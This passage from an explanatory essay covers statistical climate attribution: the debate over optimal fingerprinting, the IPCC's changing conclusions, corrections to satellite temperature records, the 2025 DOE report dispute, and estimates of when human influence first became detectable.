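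*Estimating signal amplitudes in optimal fingerprinting, part I* (Allen and Stott, 2003) proposed total least squares as a remedy. Ordinary regression assumes that only the observations contain error. With one cause, it fits a line to a graph of observations against predictions by minimising the vertical distances between the points and the line. Total least squares allows for error in the predictions too. It rescales the data so that the noise has the same variance in each direction, then minimises the perpendicular distances.

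The correction matters most for the upper end of the interval. Allen and Stott imagine an observed trend of 2 units and a trend of 1 unit in the average of four model runs. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the observations and 0.5 in the average. The obvious estimate of the scaling factor is 2, and if the simulated trend were exact, there would be a 0.6% chance that the true factor was above 4.5. Allowing for noise in the simulated trend raises that chance to about 13%, because the true simulated trend may be close to 0, which would make the ratio very large.

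This makes little difference to whether an effect is detected, but it matters much more for estimating how large the effect might be. Allen and Stott stressed that running the climate model more times was still better than correcting for noise afterwards. Three or four runs might be enough for greenhouse gases, whose signal is strong, but the weaker response to changes in the sun's output would probably need more.

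### McKitrick's critique

The regression method had been in use for two decades when the economist Ross McKitrick argued, in a comment in the journal *Climate Dynamics*, that its statistical basis was unsound. McKitrick (2021), in *The IPCC’s attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*, sets out the case for a wider audience. His main objection concerns the Gauss-Markov theorem, which gives the conditions under which least squares is the most precise of all linear, unbiased estimators. (An unbiased estimator is right on average.)

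As he describes it, the theorem has two conditions. The errors must have constant variance, and their expected value must not depend on the explanatory variables, which here are the fingerprints. Allen and Tett used the control run to rescale the data so that the noise would meet the first condition, and then relied on the theorem. They did not state the second condition, and McKitrick could find no one in the field who had tested for it. If the second condition fails, the scaling factors can be badly wrong and may even have the wrong sign. It could fail as in the example with the missing cause, where B's effect ends up in the error term and overlaps with A's fingerprint.

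McKitrick also objected to the variance estimate. He argued that the reduced noise matrix that analysts take from a control run does not approach the true matrix, however many observations they have, so the theorem cannot apply. He recommended the econometrician Halbert White's 1980 method, which estimates uncertainty from the regression's own residuals. Because White's method needs no climate model, it would remove one source of doubt, but its standard form assumes that errors at different places are unrelated, and weather often affects many places together.

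McKitrick also argued that the method cannot test whether greenhouse gases have no effect, because the climate model behind the weights already assumes a large one. This argument is less convincing logically, since greenhouse gases do not rise in a control run and the test needs only a realistic simulation of natural variability. It has some merit in practice, because a model's treatment of clouds and oceans affects both its natural variability and its response to greenhouse gases.

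Finally, McKitrick criticized the residual test. Allen and Tett had described its hypothesis in words but had not written it mathematically, proved that r² has the stated distribution under clear assumptions, or shown how often the test would detect a real fault. McKitrick complained that researchers had nonetheless treated passing the test as validation of the whole regression. Allen and Tett's own warnings about the test support him on that point.

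McKitrick wrote that some past findings might be correct, but that nobody could know from this method. In an earlier draft, he also ran regressions with nine climate models, found that they failed standard tests of the second condition, and reported that the greenhouse signal was no longer detectable after he applied standard remedies. The *Journal of Climate* rejected that draft. By McKitrick's account, Tett supported publication, but another reviewer and the editor disliked the alternative method, so McKitrick published the theoretical part separately.

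### Allen's reply and the dispute over newer methods

Allen replied in an email to *The Epoch Times*, quoted in its article *Statistical Method Used to Link Climate Change to Greenhouse Gases Challenged* (2021). He accepted that fully addressing the criticisms might have made some difference 20 years earlier, when the signal was weak, but said the signal was now much stronger. He thought that the 1999 method might be too cautious, because climate models can overstate the noise, and that McKitrick had exaggerated the importance of the residual test. He compared the critique to telling people to stop driving because of a fault in the Model-T Ford, since newer methods had replaced the 1999 one.

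Other researchers disagreed about the consequences of McKitrick's criticism. Aurélien Ribes, who had developed some of the newer methods, did not expect a large effect on the results and called the findings on global average temperature very robust. The economist Richard Tol sided with McKitrick and said researchers would have to redo many papers, but added that this did not mean climate change was unreal or that greenhouse gases could not be its cause.

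McKitrick answered that the newer methods had the same faults. He then tested total least squares in simulations with 200 imaginary locations, each repeated 20,000 times, in which he knew the true scaling factors (McKitrick 2022). Total least squares gave the right answer on average when the regression included every cause and the noise in the fingerprints and observations was equal. When the regression omitted a cause and the true scaling factor was above 0, the estimates were too high, even if the omitted cause was unrelated to the others. He preferred ordinary regression in many cases because its bias is at least predictable.

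In later simulations, described in *Climate attribution method overstates “fingerprints” of external forcing*, McKitrick (2023) allowed the human and natural fingerprints to be correlated. Their correlation averaged −0.6 in the climate models he examined. He reports that total least squares could then give a large positive scaling factor for greenhouse gases even when the true one was 0. This would be a false detection, which is more serious than an error in the size of a real effect.

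Much of this dispute is about whether analysts know how noisy the fingerprints are compared with the observations. According to McKitrick, a reviewer at each of the two climate journals that rejected the later paper insisted that analysts do know this, because an average of n runs has 1/√n times the noise of a single run. McKitrick replied that this gives the right ratio only if a single run is exactly as noisy as the real climate. Both sides are right about the arithmetic, so the answer again depends on how well the models simulate natural variability.

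Later statistical work supports some of his concerns about precision. *Optimal Fingerprinting with Estimating Equations* concludes that the usual estimators are less efficient than researchers believed and that their intervals are too narrow, because the weights come from an unreliable noise matrix. It offers an alternative to total least squares that does not require exactly correct weights. *Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations reaffirms anthropogenic effect* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to recent observations and climate models and again found a human influence on global warming. That finding therefore does not depend on total least squares, although the findings of individual studies with weaker signals may.

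### Two conditions for the method to hold

In May 2022 three statisticians and climate scientists assessed the 1999 method in the light of McKitrick's comment. Chen, Chen and Mu (2022), in *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies*, concluded that it survives much of his criticism under two conditions:

- The control run is independent of the observations.
- The control run gives a consistent estimate of the noise in the observations, meaning one that approaches the true covariance matrix as the simulation gets longer.

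Substituting Xa + u for y in the formula for the estimate shows what each condition does:

â − a = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀC⁻¹u

The left-hand side is the error in the scaling factors. If the noise u averages zero whatever the fingerprints and weights are, so does the error. This is true even if C is wrong, because C only determines how the formula weights the noise. Independence therefore keeps the estimates right on average. An accurate C makes them as precise as possible and gives the correct margin of error.

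If only the second condition fails, the scaling factors remain unbiased and consistent but are no longer optimal. The intervals, on which claims of detection depend, may also be too narrow. In the first example, if the true noise were twice the estimate, the correct margins would be plus or minus 0.64, and the analyst could still detect both causes. If it were three times the estimate, the margins would be plus or minus 0.96, and the analyst could only just detect A and could not detect B. This supports Allen's point that a strong signal can survive errors that would undermine a weak one. Chen and colleagues considered the residual test a valid check on whether the simulated noise matches the real noise, but it is unclear how often the test would catch a mismatch.

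A failure of the first condition is more serious because it could bias the estimates. If modellers had adjusted the control run to fit the same observations, the weights could depend on the noise in those observations. An analyst could avoid this bias by choosing weights without using the observations, such as equal weights for every indicator. The estimates would then be less precise, and the analyst would need another source for the margin of error.

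Even if the control run meets both conditions, omitting a cause whose pattern resembles one of the fingerprints can bias the estimates. The omitted cause's effect becomes part of u, which then no longer averages zero. In the example with similar patterns, omitting B would give A an average scaling factor between 1.9 and 2.0, however the analyst weighted the three indicators. Climate scientists guard against this mainly with physics, which narrows the list of plausible causes and predicts a pattern for each one.

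## 1990 to 2026: How the finding of human influence won acceptance

Most governments and journalists learned about these statistical results from the IPCC's assessment reports. The scientists who write the reports judge how much confidence published research deserves, but do no new research for them. They also answer reviewers' comments, and government delegates then approve a summary line by line. The lecture *On human fingerprints of climate change* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) sets out side by side the main conclusions of all six reports from 1990 to 2021.

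### 1990 and 1995: The missing warming

In 1990 the IPCC thought that "unequivocal detection" of the enhanced greenhouse effect was "not likely for a decade or more". Several groups had already found a statistically significant warming trend over the previous century, but the IPCC did not consider this enough, because the climate had changed by similar amounts before people could have been responsible. The IPCC also used "detection" in a stricter sense than later researchers did. It required the observed changes to match detailed predictions of greenhouse warming, which is closer to what scientists now call attribution.

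Models driven by greenhouse gases alone simulated more warming than thermometers showed. Either the climate was less sensitive than the models suggested, or something was offsetting part of the warming. Sulphate aerosols were the obvious candidate, since they reflect sunlight. In 1995 John Mitchell and colleagues at the UK's Hadley Centre added them to a coupled model. This brought the simulated warming of recent decades closer to observations and lowered the forecast of future warming from 0.3°C to 0.2°C per decade.

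A cooling influence of uncertain strength can make almost any model fit the global average temperature. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that the more sensitive models tended to include stronger aerosol cooling, which helped to explain why models with different projections of future warming all reproduced past temperatures. Matching the regional pattern of temperature change was a harder test. Sulphate particles stay in the lower atmosphere for only days, so they cool mainly industrial regions and areas downwind, whereas carbon dioxide spreads around the world. Analysts could therefore look for this uneven pattern as well as for the reduction in total warming.

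By late 1995 the IPCC had simulations with aerosols, better coupled models and the first results from pattern studies by Hegerl's and Santer's groups, which were published in final form only in 1996. It concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Its summary added that the signal was still emerging from natural variability, which limited scientists' ability to quantify the influence.

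### The attack on Benjamin Santer

Santer, then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led the writing of chapter 8, on detection and attribution. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, had struggled to find anyone for the job. Santer persuaded his co-authors to discuss the uncertainties in models and observations at length, although other chapters covered them too.

Some governments' comments on the chapter did not arrive until delegates met in Madrid in November 1995. The delegates argued at length over how to describe the human influence, until Bolin proposed "discernible". The IPCC then required Santer to revise the chapter in response to the comments and make it consistent with the agreed summary.

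The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, accused him of "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that someone had changed the chapter after its authors and reviewers accepted it. He called this "a disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". The deleted sentences included one to the effect that no study had yet attributed the observed change to human causes.

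Santer and his co-authors replied that the IPCC's procedures called for the revisions, and that he had cut a closing summary because no other chapter had one. The presidents of the American Meteorological Society and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research supported him in an open letter.

Seitz was right that the text had changed and lost some cautious sentences. But the draft of 5 October, written before the Madrid meeting, already said that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", so the conclusion did not come from the politicians. Santer had not removed the uncertainty either. *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997) quotes a passage from the published chapter that describes statements about detection and attribution as "inherently probabilistic", with no simple yes-or-no answers.

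The procedure was harder to defend. When scientists edit a chapter to agree with a summary that governments have negotiated, outsiders can reasonably ask whether the chapter's conclusions came from the evidence or from the negotiation. In 1999 the IPCC added review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with reviewers' comments.

Patrick Michaels and Paul Knappenberger published a more substantial criticism in *Nature* in December 1996. Santer's group had used weather-balloon data from 1963 to 1987, although records were available from 1958 to 1995. The longer record no longer showed much of the warming in the middle of the southern troposphere, which had contributed to the match. Santer's group replied that the broad contrast between a warmer troposphere and a cooler stratosphere remained. The exchange showed how much a detail of the pattern could depend on the choice of dates,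 and a longer record was the best remedy.

### 2001 to 2021: From "likely" to "unequivocal"

In 2001 the IPCC found "new and stronger evidence" that human activities had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It rated this conclusion "likely", meaning a chance of at least two in three. The temperature record now included the very warm late 1990s, and reconstructions from tree rings and other natural records suggested that the 20th century's warming was unusual. Researchers could also use the regression method to compare human and natural causes directly. Simulations that included the sun and volcanoes could reproduce the warming after 1950 only when they also included human influences.

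In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC called the warming of the climate "unequivocal", but as Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out, it used weaker language about the cause. It judged it "very likely", or at least 90% probable, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. By then scientists had found a human influence in the heat content of the oceans and in the average temperature of every inhabited continent, so the case relied less on a single global average. They had also resolved most of a long-running conflict with the satellite record.

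By 2013 the IPCC had raised the probability to at least 95%, or "extremely likely", and called human influence the "dominant cause". It had longer records and a new generation of models, and could say more about how much each cause had contributed. The world had warmed by about 0.65°C between 1951 and 2010, and the best estimate of the human contribution was about the same. The sun, volcanoes and internal variability had each contributed between −0.1°C and 0.1°C.

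In 2021 the IPCC dropped the probability and wrote that it is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean, and land". IPCC's *Human influence on the climate system* (2021) says the evidence had grown steadily stronger since 1995, with this as the latest step. Warming had continued, so the signal was much larger than in 2013, while the noise was about the same. The IPCC now estimated the human contribution since the late 19th century at about 1.07°C (likely range 0.8°C to 1.3°C), compared with observed warming of 1.06°C.

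The IPCC's claim changed from report to report, so the rising probabilities don't all refer to the same statement. In 2007 it referred to greenhouse gases, and in 2013 to all human influences together. The 2021 sentence leaves out the word "most", so it is more certain partly because the claim is weaker, although the estimate of 1.07°C gives the missing amount.

### Errors in the satellite record

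Since late 1978, satellites have measured microwaves given off by oxygen in the air, which scientists use to calculate the temperature of thick layers of the atmosphere. John Christy and Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville built the first long record from these data. Through much of the 1990s, their record showed no warming in the lower troposphere, while climate models predicted that this layer would warm at least as fast as the surface. Critics took this discrepancy as strong evidence against the models.

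In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, at the company Remote Sensing Systems, pointed out that the satellites were slowly losing height. The calculation of lower-troposphere temperature combined views at different angles, and these angles changed as a satellite sank, creating a false cooling. Correcting for this raised the trend for 1979 to 1995 from −0.05°C to +0.07°C per decade.

The time of day at which the satellites passed over a given place also drifted. After some years, a satellite that had first passed over at two in the afternoon might pass over several hours later, when the air was cooler. Christy and Spencer had adjusted for this, but in 2005 Wentz and his colleague Carl Mears showed that part of the adjustment had the wrong sign. Christy and Spencer accepted the correction, which raised their trend from about 0.09°C to 0.12°C per decade. Mears and Wentz's own figure was 0.19°C.

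Another difficulty was that the measurements for the middle of the troposphere included some microwaves from the stratosphere, where cooling hid part of the warming below. In 2004, Qiang Fu and colleagues published a way to remove the stratosphere's contribution. Two years later, a US government assessment, which Christy co-wrote, concluded that models and observations no longer conflicted globally. It did not resolve a disagreement about the tropics.

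That disagreement continues. Christy, Spencer and three others wrote *Critical Review of Impacts of GHG Emissions on the US Climate* (2025) for the US Department of Energy (DOE). In one of its comparisons, observed warming trends in the tropical troposphere from 1979 to 2024 are lower than those of every model. The IPCC's 2021 report also found that most models had overestimated the warming of the upper tropical troposphere. The models correctly show warming there but appear to exaggerate the amount.

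Errors like these are more troublesome than ordinary noise, because taking more readings from a sinking satellite would only have measured the false cooling more precisely. Wentz and his colleagues found the mistakes because they could process the same raw data independently. They also had a reason to look, since the record conflicted with the models. But if scientists check only the data that disagree with their theory, their corrections will tend to favour the theory. In this case, anyone could confirm the main corrections without a climate model, because they depended on the satellites' known orbits and on the sign of a calculation. The people who kept the record also agreed with the corrections.

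### Attributing single events

The methods so far apply to trends over decades. Event attribution asks how human influence has changed the chance of a particular flood, drought or heatwave. Researchers run climate models with and without human influence and count how often an event at least as severe occurs in each. If p₁ is its probability in the present climate and p₀ its probability without human influence, the fraction of attributable risk is

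FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁

If human influence raises the chance of a heatwave in any year from 1% to 4%, the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. On average, three in four such heatwaves in the present climate would not have happened without human influence, though nobody can tell which ones.

Myles Allen had legal uses in mind when he proposed applying this measure to the climate in a 2003 essay, *Liability for climate change*. Civil courts often ask whether a cause was more likely than not to have produced the harm, and a fraction above 0.5, meaning the risk has more than doubled, seems to meet that test. Multnomah County in Oregon has sued oil companies over the 2021 heatwave, relying partly on such research. But attribution is only one step in a legal claim. In May 2025 a German court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage abroad, but it dismissed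 a Peruvian farmer's case against the energy company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too low. Speakers at a June 2026 conference at Columbia University, summarised in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #36 2026* (2026), recommended attribution studies for lawsuits and disaster planning, but also discussed the need to explain the studies' uncertainties clearly.

The group World Weather Attribution often publishes studies within days or weeks of a disaster, before other scientists have reviewed them. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that such studies serve to win headlines and lawsuits. The group does time its studies to reach people while they are paying attention, and the severe events that make the news are not a random sample of the weather. But it uses published methods and sometimes reports finding little human influence, as it did for the drought in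 Madagascar that began in 2019. The estimate of p₀ is a more serious problem. The DOE report objects that about 130 years of reliable records cannot include all the extremes that nature produces, so analysts have to make assumptions about natural variability. In the heatwave example, if the natural chance were 2% instead of 1%, the fraction would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and a court might reach a different verdict.

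### The 2025 challenge to the stratospheric fingerprint

The DOE report came out on 29 July 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five people to write it: Christy, Spencer, the climate scientist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and Ross McKitrick, the critic of the regression method. According to Carbon Brief, they compiled it in two months. On the day the report came out, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to revoke its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles.

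The most direct challenge to the fingerprint evidence was a short passage on the stratosphere in the DOE report. It stated that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000 while the surface and troposphere also warmed, "a pattern that is not found in climate model simulations". If this were right, one of the best ways to distinguish warming caused by greenhouse gases from warming caused by the sun would have failed. The passage cited a 2018 analysis of weather balloon data that had found slight warming between 15 and 30 kilometres, and a 2023 paper by Santer's group. Two days later, Santer told the news agency AFP that the report "completely misrepresents my work" (*US Energy Department misrepresents climate science in new report*, 2025).

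In February 2026, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) published a formal reply, *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*, which explains how the cooling differs by height. In the lower stratosphere, roughly 15 to 20 kilometres up, ozone loss had caused much of the earlier cooling. The ozone layer began to recover after governments restricted the chemicals responsible under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and cooling at that height weakened, a change that models reproduce. In the middle and upper stratosphere, where carbon dioxide has a stronger cooling effect, rapid cooling continued. In a talk the following month, *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature*, Santer (2026) compared satellite data with models for three layers between 25 and 50 kilometres and found no warming since 2000 in any layer.

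The DOE report had therefore treated a change in one layer as evidence about the whole stratosphere. It also overstated the change in that layer. According to the IPCC passage it quoted, most datasets showed no significant trend there between 2000 and 2019.

A second paper by Santer's group, in August 2026, covered the tropics. The researchers traced the DOE claim to an unpublished graph that Koonin had shown in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin. The graph showed the tropical lower stratosphere warming by an average of about 0.27°C per decade. RealClimate's *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), a mocking post on a climate scientists' blog, reports that the correct trends are within 0.1°C of zero. Christy confirmed that the data in the graph were wrong. With the correct data, the lower stratosphere was the one layer where the observed trends did not clearly differ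 from those in control runs. Models predict only a small signal there, so that layer is a poor place to look for evidence for or against the fingerprint.

Santer's group also overstated its case in the abstract of the August paper, which Skeptical Science reprinted, by saying that the DOE report gave no references or data for its claim. The report did cite the balloon study, although that study's data ended in 2015 and could not support a statement about the whole stratosphere.

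Other scientists had already widely criticised the report. Dessler and Kopp summarised a review that the experts had organised themselves in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Waldman (2026) reported in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* that emails released in a lawsuit showed the department's own scientists had called the report misleading and unjustified.

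The DOE authors have not answered as a group. McKitrick (2026) says in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* that court-imposed conditions prevent them from doing so or from publishing a revised version. Two environmental groups had sued, and in January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program). McKitrick considers the charge of secrecy unfair because, he writes, the IPCC chooses its authors in private and forbids reviewers to share drafts, whereas his group invited public comments on its draft and knew that everyone would see them. He has a point about the IPCC, but its authors answer their reviewers before they publish, while the EPA cited the DOE draft before the DOE authors had answered anyone. In February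 2026 the University of East Anglia, where Santer is an honorary professor, noted that the department had neither corrected nor withdrawn the draft.

### What made the finding credible

The fingerprint in this dispute was predicted in 1967, when Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated how temperature at each height would respond if carbon dioxide rose from 300 to 600 parts per million. In their calculation, the troposphere warmed and the stratosphere cooled. The satellite record began more than a decade later, so nobody could have adjusted the calculation to fit it. The calculation predicted the pattern of temperature change better than the amount, and it did not include ozone loss.

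Physical theory also let scientists test rival explanations, such as a brighter sun. Without a theory of how each cause works, a matching pattern would have been only a correlation, and critics could always have proposed another unknown cycle as the cause.

Agreement between sources that were at least partly independent was important to the finding's acceptance. Santer and colleagues list a dozen climate variables, including ocean heat, water vapour and snowpack, that have changed in physically consistent ways, and different instruments monitor many of them. They also find the same vertical fingerprint in nine climate models. However, many of the variables respond to the same warming, and the models share components, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. The satellite record was more persuasive in one respect, because Christy and Spencer doubted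 the models and still had to revise their trend upwards.

Criticism helped when it was specific enough to check. Michaels and Knappenberger pointed to particular years, and McKitrick's critique led other statisticians to state the conditions the regression method requires. The attack on Santer's honesty helped the science much less, although it exposed a weakness in the IPCC's procedures.

The IPCC compared the studies but produced none of this evidence itself. It also made its authors respond to objections and expressed the result in terms that readers could compare from one report to the next. Specialists might have been convinced without the IPCC, but most other people cannot check the statistics. Their main reason to trust the result was probably that the IPCC had already weighed the objections.

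### Scientific and political acceptance

Political decisions followed a different timetable. Governments adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992, partly as a precaution, when the IPCC still thought detection was years away. In 1997, after the "discernible" finding, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that required cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators were voting on who should pay, and neither decision depended on whether scientists had separated the human signal from the noise.

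In February 2026 the EPA revoked the endangerment finding, arguing that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate greenhouse gases. The draft had relied heavily on the DOE report, but the final rule did not dispute the science. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency wrote in a footnote that it would not rely on the DOE report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine had meanwhile concluded that the evidence of harm was stronger than in 2009, and environmental groups had warned that the agency might lose in court if it ignored this conclusion.

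The strength of the science seems to have limited the arguments the government was willing to defend in court, but it did not prevent the repeal. In March 2026, 24 states and a number of cities and counties asked a federal appeals court to overturn the repeal, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

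## How early human influence could have been detected

People had been burning coal on an industrial scale for more than a century before the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on climate in 1995. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a slow change takes time to exceed the climate's internal variability. The rest came from a shortage of instruments and theory, and from looking at parts of the climate where that variability is large. Climate scientists have recently tried to estimate how much sooner they could have detected human influence with good measurements of the right variables. They do this by estimating the time of emergence, the date when a signal first exceeds internal variability at a stated level of confidence.

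### A cooler upper atmosphere by 1885

In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) imagined that scientists in 1860 could measure temperatures throughout the atmosphere as accurately as scientists can today. Because no such measurements exist, they used simulations from nine climate models. The simulations included estimates of past changes in greenhouse gases, particle pollution, land use, volcanic activity and the sun. They tracked how closely the simulated temperatures matched the human fingerprint, fitted trends to that match over longer and longer periods, and compared those trends with the ones natural variability could produce over periods of the same length.

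The cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere, about 25 to 50 kilometres up, could have been detected with high confidence by about 1885, only 25 years after the imagined monitoring began. With measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone, detection would have taken until 1894. Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* explains that carbon dioxide rose by only 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024. In the troposphere, the human signal emerged only in the second half of the 20th century. Scientists have generally dated the surface temperature signal to the early to mid-20th century, according to Freedman's *Scientists looked back in time to find the first signs*.

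Satellite data help explain why human influence could be detected so much earlier in the stratosphere than in the troposphere. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature*, calculated signal-to-noise ratios for 1986 to 2022. The ratio was between 4.6 and 6.6 for the troposphere and 49.3 for the middle and upper stratosphere. The signal was stronger in the upper layers, which cooled by about 2°C while the troposphere warmed by 0.7°C to 0.8°C, but this accounts for only part of the difference. Natural variability over several decades is also smaller in the upper layers, and its pattern differs from the human fingerprint. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere at every latitude, whereas natural movements of air tend to cool the tropics while warming higher latitudes, or the reverse. These opposing changes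 largely cancel out when an analyst looks for cooling everywhere. In the troposphere, natural changes look more like the human fingerprint.

The date of 1885 comes from a thought experiment. Global monitoring of the atmosphere did not begin until the 1940s, with weather balloons. Scientists knew by the mid-19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, but Manabe and Wetherald did not publish their prediction that it would cool the stratosphere until 1967. An observer in 1885 with perfect instruments might have noticed the cooling without having any reason to connect it with coal.

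The result also depends on how realistic the models are. The detection in the satellite data would fail only if the models underestimated natural variability in the upper stratosphere by more than a factor of ten, and Santer and colleagues found no evidence of such an error. But the 1885 signal had only just crossed the detection threshold, so a much smaller error could undo that detection. The models also simulated more stratospheric cooling between 1986 and 2022 than the satellites measured. If they overestimate the 19th-century cooling too, the real signal would have emerged later, though probably still well before the warming below the stratosphere.

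### Ozone loss by 1957

Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, carried out a similar thought experiment for stratospheric ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Guan and colleagues assumed that instruments as good as modern satellites had measured ozone at every height since 1950. They used 16 runs of one model of the atmosphere and its chemistry, with the same emissions, volcanic eruptions and solar output but slightly different starting conditions. They took the average of the runs as the signal and each run's departures from that average as the noise. They considered a signal to have emerged once the trend since 1950 exceeded 1.96 times the noise and stayed above that level until 2000.

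The first signal of ozone depletion appeared in 1957 in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, 17 years before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The main cause at that stage was carbon tetrachloride. According to MIT News' *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole*, people had used it for dry cleaning and degreasing since the 1930s. Industrial records and measurements of air trapped in old snow indicate that its concentration had reached 30 to 40 parts per trillion by 1950, when all CFCs combined were below 10.

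Ozone losses were largest nearer the poles, but ozone in the tropical upper stratosphere varies so little that even a small loss there stood out. The signal in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, where the hole later formed, emerged in 1976. The total amount of ozone overhead, which policymakers have traditionally relied on, was a poor early indicator because changes at different heights can mask one another. Between 1950 and 1960, its natural variability was at least twice as large as the simulated loss at every latitude, so measurements of the total alone would not have revealed the loss.

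Guan and colleagues made detection easier by first removing the effect of the sun's 11-year cycle. Without that step, the earliest detection date moves from 1957 to 1963. The evidence for the 1950s also comes from a single model, because the nine-model simulations they used as a check begin in 1960. Satellite data suggest that the main model simulates year-to-year variability well, but the comparison covers only ten years, which is too short to check how much 15-year trends vary.

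The emergence date also relies on hindsight. An analyst in 1957 could not have known that the signal would stay above the threshold until 2000. Testing the trend every year would also have created several chances of a false alarm, so waiting for more data would have been sensible. At the time, nobody had worked out how chlorine from industrial chemicals destroys ozone. Guan and colleagues knew the cause because they had put it into the model. Their date is therefore when the signal became large enough to detect, and convincing other scientists would have taken longer.

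### How long a steady trend takes to emerge

A simplified calculation, intended only as an illustration, shows how the time of emergence depends on the noise. Suppose an analyst takes one reading a year for n years. The readings follow a straight line plus noise that has a standard deviation of s and is independent from year to year. The standard error of the fitted slope is s divided by the square root of the sum of the squared distances between each year and the midpoint of the record. For n consecutive years that sum is (n³ − n)/12, so

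standard error = s × √(12 / (n³ − n))

With three readings, for example, the distances from the midpoint are −1, 0 and 1. Their squares add up to 2, which equals (27 − 3)/12. The formula contains n³ because a longer record has more readings, and they extend further from the midpoint. Doubling the length of a record reduces the standard error by a factor of nearly three.

If detection requires a trend of b a year to be at least two standard errors, the record must be long enough that

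n³ − n ≥ 48 × (s/b)²

For a trend of 0.1s a year, the right-hand side is 4,800. Sixteen years of readings give 4,080 and 17 give 4,896, so detection takes 17 years. If support for a policy shifts by 0.2 percentage points a year and the noise is two points, the trend is 0.1s a year. An annual survey of that support that began in 2023 would reach the threshold in 2039.

Halving the noise reduces the right-hand side to 1,200 and the time to 11 years. Correlation between one year's noise and the next lengthens the time, because correlated noise drifts up or down for years and can look like a trend. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) multiplies the standard error by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), where φ is the correlation. If φ is 0.6, the standard error doubles and detection takes 27 years.

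Even these detection times are optimistic, because if the true trend is exactly two standard errors, noise will push the estimate below the threshold about half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, Weatherhead and colleagues require the trend to be 3.3 standard errors.

| Noise | Years until the trend equals two standard errors | Years for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation s, independent | 17 | 24 |
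| Standard deviation s/2, independent | 11 | 15 |
| Standard deviation s, correlation of 0.6 | 27 | 38 |

*Illustrative times for a steady trend of 0.1s a year, with one reading a year.*

With only four annual readings, n³ − n is 60 and the trend must be about 0.9s a year. In the survey example, support would have to move by 1.8 points a year, nine times the assumed rate. If the analyst must also estimate the noise from those four readings, the formula in Thompson, Barnes and colleagues (2015), *Quantifying the Role of Internal Climate Variability in Future Climate Trends*, would require a trend of 4.3 standard errors instead of two, or 1.9s a year.

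In a more realistic test, Thompson and colleagues used the same formula, with the noise from a control run, to predict how much 50-year trends would differ among 40 simulations of one climate model. The predictions for winter temperature and precipitation were accurate over most of the world. An analyst with a good record of the noise can therefore estimate the uncertainty in a future trend without running dozens of simulations.

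A short baseline, however, gives only a rough idea of how long detection will take. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated from ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan that a trend of 0.3% a year would take about 14 years to detect there. With only two years of monthly data to estimate the correlation in the noise, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years. They also found that a sudden shift in the readings, such as one caused by a new instrument, could lengthen the wait by 50% or more.

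The time to emergence also depends on how emergence is defined. *Emergence time of CO2-forced European summer climate trends* requires the change to exceed two standard deviations of a single year's noise, so that people would feel it every year. A trend of 0.1 standard deviations a year takes 20 years to reach that level. All these calculations assume a steady trend, and an effect that accelerated as more people adopted a technology would take a different amount of time to emerge.

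### Choosing what to measure

Researchers who want an early warning should look for variables with little noise and a distinctive response to the suspected cause, even if people care more about other variables. The influence of carbon dioxide is easier to detect in temperatures 40 kilometres up than in those at the surface, although surface temperatures affect daily life far more. For AI, the vocabulary of published writing may be a similarly sensitive indicator.

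Early detection depends on a distinctive response as well as low noise. Ozone in the upper stratosphere has little internal variability, but it varies with the solar cycle, so leaving that cycle in the data delayed detection by six years. Cooling in the lower stratosphere was also ambiguous, because ozone loss contributed to it.

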